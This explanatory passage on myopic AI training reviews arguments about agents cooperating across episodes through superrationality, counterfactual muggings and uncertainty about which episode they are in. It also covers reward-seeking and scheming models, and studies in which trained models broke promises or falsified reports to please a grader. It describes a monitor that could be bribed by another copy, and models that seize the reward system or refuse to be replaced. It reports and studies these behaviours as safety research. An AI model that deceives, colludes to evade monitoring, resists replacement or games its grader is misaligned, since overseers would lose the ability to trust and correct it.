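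Dai had been thinking of an oracle trained by supervised learning, which gives one answer per episode and may not learn any discounting that it could extend. Dai also asked why designers shouldn't set the discount factor within the episode to zero as well. But Dai added that a model's aims can go wrong in so many ways that researchers should probably try to solve the general problem instead of blocking particular failures.

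The two arguments apply to different situations. Dai's applies only if training includes cases where concern for later episodes lowers the model's reward in the current one. Where it doesn't, the reward gives gradient descent no push to remove that concern, and Hubinger's point about simplicity matters more.

### A button that takes points from the next episode

*Open Problems with Myopia* studies this with a small example. In each episode, an agent can press a button or refrain. Pressing gives it 1 point now and takes 10 points from the next episode. An agent that refrains gives up reward now for reward later, as a deceptive agent would. Designers therefore want an agent that presses the button every time.

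Suppose an agent gives the next episode's reward a weight w. It compares the 1 point it gains by pressing with a loss of 10w, so it presses whenever w is below 0.1. If training pushes w down to 0.05, the agent always presses and cannot improve its score on this task. But if it later has to choose between 1 point now and 100 points in the next episode, it will take the later reward, which it values at 5. Dai's argument therefore works only to the extent that training includes choices that would reveal a small concern for the future.

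The essay's more surprising claim is that an agent with w = 0 might also refrain. The agent's total depends on its own choice and on the choice made in the previous episode:

| Current choice | Previous agent pressed | Previous agent refrained |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −9 | 1 |
| Refrain | −10 | 0 |

If the agent treats the previous choice as settled, pressing is better by 1 point in either column. But the previous agent had the same program and faced the same decision, so the current agent may think that the two choices match. It then compares −9 if both press with 0 if both refrain. Refraining looks better by 9 points, even though the agent cares only about its own episode and can't change what happened before it.

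This kind of reasoning is called superrationality. The agents behave as if they had agreed that each would refrain if and only if its predecessor did. They don't have to be certain that they think alike. If an agent believes that its predecessor's choice matches its own with probability p, it expects 1 − 10p from pressing and −10(1 − p) from refraining, so it prefers to refrain if p is above 0.55.

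### Not knowing which episode it is

An agent can also refrain because it doesn't know which step it is at. In a variant of the example, pressing takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent at step 5 would lose nothing by pressing. But if it thinks there is a chance q that it is past step 1,000, its expected gain from pressing is 1 − 10q points, so it refrains whenever q is above 10 per cent. It doesn't have to reason about similar agents, because it is only avoiding a loss that it might suffer itself.

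The essay's second illustration has two selfish players, Alice and Bob. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1, and if both defect, each loses 1. A player never scores less by defecting than by cooperating. Now suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the game swaps their actions, so that each gets the result of the other's choice. When one cooperates and the other defects, each expects the average of 2 and −1, which is 0.5. Alice now does better by cooperating whatever Bob does. She expects 1 instead of 0.5 if he cooperates, and 0.5 instead of −1 if he defects.

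A model that can't tell whether it is in training or in use might behave deceptively for a similar reason. The deception may hurt it slightly in one situation and benefit it greatly in the other.

In a comment on Wei Dai's post, Ofer described a related danger for oracles. An oracle that cares only about its current score might cause people to run many copies of it under conditions that almost guarantee a perfect score. It would do this to raise the probability that it was one of those copies, not because it cared about them. Paul Christiano replied that episodic training would penalise this behaviour if it occurred during training, so the remaining danger is a model that starts behaving this way only after training.

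In another of the essay's cases, an agent can press STOP, which gives it 1 point and ends everything, or DEFERENCE, which takes 1 point from it and gives 10 to the agent in the previous episode. STOP seems better for an agent that already exists. But the agent might be a simulation that its predecessor is running to decide whether to let it exist, in which case it might have to press DEFERENCE to exist at all. Philosophers call this kind of problem a counterfactual mugging. A deployed model that reasoned this way might defer to the aims of earlier versions of itself.

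A model could also refrain from pressing the button because its goal is not to press it, and that goal is perfectly short-sighted. Any sequence of actions fits some myopic utility function, as in the triviality objection, so even proof that a model is myopic would not show that it presses the button. The essay describes a more worrying example, a model whose short-sighted goal is to do well under gradient descent. It calls this unlikely in practice because the goal seems more complicated than most goals that developers train for, and training probably can't reach it through stages that each improve performance.

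### Making the agent reason more simply

*Open Problems with Myopia* suggests looking for a "dumb decision theory" under which an agent defects against copies of itself, tries to cheat on any deal with other episodes, never wonders which agent it is, and rejects counterfactual muggings. The agent should also never change itself to reason differently or build another agent that does.

Causal decision theory, which tells an agent to consider only what its own action causes, meets most of these requirements. It fails the last one because an agent that follows it can often expect to do better by changing how it will reason in future. A commenter objected that an agent can be certain of its position and still be dangerous, for example if it is certain that it lives in a simulation. Designers would have to give it quite specific beliefs about its origins, which the commenter thought would be about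 as hard as aligning it. The same objection applies to BoMAI, the agent in the sealed room, which plans with only its most probable model of the world. This stops it from acting on a slight suspicion that it is being simulated, but it could still act on a belief that it probably is.

### What ordinary training would do to cooperation

Another commenter was more hopeful, arguing that policy-gradient training teaches reward-seeking agents not to cooperate across episodes, as long as training includes situations where they could.

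In the button example, suppose an agent presses the button in 20 per cent of episodes, choosing at random each time. The previous agent's choice then lowers its reward by 2 points on average, whether or not it presses. It therefore averages 1 − 2 = −1 points when it presses and −2 when it refrains. Training makes pressing more common until the agent presses every time and gets −9 points per episode, although it would have got 0 by never pressing. The superrational agent is right that agents who refrain do better as a group, but policy-gradient training compares one agent's actions with each other, and pressing always has the higher average reward.

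This reply assumes that successive choices are independent and that nobody selects whole agents by their results, since algorithms that reward success across episodes can restore cooperation. It also depends on episodes affecting each other in training, because otherwise an agent can hold any theory about its predecessors without losing reward. Developers could create such effects by having a model report on its own earlier work and rewarding the report separately. A model that covered up faults in that work would then score worse in the current episode.

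The commenter saw two gaps. First, an agent that thinks it is in a simulation may believe that the simulators reward the same behaviour as its trainers do. That belief makes no difference in training, so training does little or nothing to discourage it. Second, it seems hard to guarantee that an agent won't change how it reasons, because any long-term values it has may prevail once it thinks for long enough.

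### Models that want to do well in training

Redwood Research's 2026 essay *Fitness-Seekers*, by Alex Mallen, compares several goals a model might have if training taught it to care about success in training itself. A reward-seeker wants a high reward in the current episode. A schemer pursues reward only because it serves some long-term goal. Mallen argues that the schemer must also reason about whether seeking reward is still the best way to reach its goal. If this reasoning never changes what the model does in training, the reasoning may gradually disappear and leave a model that just wants reward.

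The same argument supports similar goals. For example, a model might care only about the return on its current action, which is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. If training gives a single, undiscounted reward at the end of an episode, every action in the episode has the same return, so this model behaves exactly like one that wants reward for the episode. MONA gives separate approval to each action, so it favours the narrower goal of return on the current action. But Mallen notes that MONA might instead produce a mixture of other motives.

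A model with the narrower goal could still be useful for long tasks. Developers could train it with MONA, then set the approval to zero when using it and tell it that every action will get the reward for the finished task. The model would then have a reason to coordinate its actions, but in choosing each one it would still care only about that action's return. Seizing power in a single action would be nearly impossible. The model could try it over several actions, but once one of them gained control of the reward system, the model would have no selfish reason at that step to reward the earlier actions that had helped. Mallen is not very reassured by this, because rewarding them would take almost no effort, so even a slight concern for the other actions could be enough to make the model do it.

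A third possibility is a model that wants to influence what the company's AI does once it is in use, and would give up reward to avoid being replaced. Developers might detect an ordinary reward-seeker with what Mallen calls an honest test, in which they actually give the model control of its own training inside an isolated container. A reward-seeker that believes them should set its reward to the maximum, even if the company then refuses to deploy it. A model that wants influence would turn the offer down. If developers keep training until their model passes such tests, they may replace a detectable short-sighted goal with a longer-sighted one that they can't detect.

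Even a model that cares only about the current episode needs some idea of when the episode ends. If it thinks of its whole deployment as one episode, it has much more time to take control. Its goals could also change while it works. Mallen suspects that long-term goals would tend to prevail as a model reflects on its aims, because a model that wants reward now has little reason to make sure it still wants the same thing later.

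### Rewards offered from a distance

Somebody other than the developer might also promise the model a reward. Suppose a company uses one copy of a model to monitor another. A monitor whose only goal is its own reward should report any misbehaviour, because it gains nothing from the other copy's success. But the other copy could promise that, after taking power, it would go back and raise the monitor's score for that piece of monitoring. Even if this happened years later, the monitor might still treat it as reward for the current episode.

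Redwood Research's essay gives reasons on both sides. A successful AI could reward the monitor so easily that the monitor might expect the reward without any promise. But the monitor might be too short-sighted to care about a reward that arrives so late. Developers could delete the record of each monitoring run so that nobody could later train on it, but the monitor might still expect to be rewarded in some other way.

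Mallen returned to the subject in February 2026 with the post *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, posted in May, still treats it as a possible danger that such models would respond to incentives from outsiders who never break into the AI project. If they do, a model could keep strictly to its episode and still act on behalf of whoever it expects to control the records in the distant future.

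### Measuring how far a model follows its grader

Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) describes a model that could cheat on a programming test but doesn't, because it decides that a grader would probably catch it. This model is seeking reward but not hacking. The boat that circled for points was hacking, even though it did not know that a reward existed.

Meinke, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI measured reward-seeking by changing what models believed about their graders. They trained each model further on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers about what different people and systems prefer. They did this rather than put the information in the prompt because a model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test.

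They always made two copies. One copy learned that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure was

(share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops) − (share of comprehensions when the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions)

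A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The opposing preference is essential because, in early trials with only one preference, models that learned what one party wanted often inferred that the others wanted it too.

To check the method, the researchers trained separate models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. The model trained to please the grader favoured it over users by 81 percentage points. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame weak training of that model, which also started out favouring the grader.

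They then examined four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided more with the grader as training went on, while their preferences among users, leadership and an invented European law changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but the evidence was mixed on two of the four main sets.

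In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
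|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model also responded much more strongly than the early one in a second test, where the temptation was to falsify reports. In a separate comparison of two open models, reward-hacking training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

The broken promises matter for the case for myopia because the lie earns reward within the same episode, so a model that disregards later rewards would still have reason to tell it. Deception that gives up reward now for reward later is therefore only part of the problem. Even a perfectly short-sighted model could deceive people whenever its grader rewards the result.

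The measurements don't show how far ahead these models look, because a model that wants only the current reward and one that pleases graders to protect a long-term goal would both side with the grader. Researchers could try to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about the consequences of pleasing the grader, such as whether the grader has any power over the model's future.

It is also unclear how general the effect is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the work on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. The effect did not appear. Reinforcement learning may make only some models more attentive to their graders, or the method may work less well on some models than others. Neither project compared ordinary training with MONA, so the prediction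 that rewarding single actions gives a model narrower goals remains untested.
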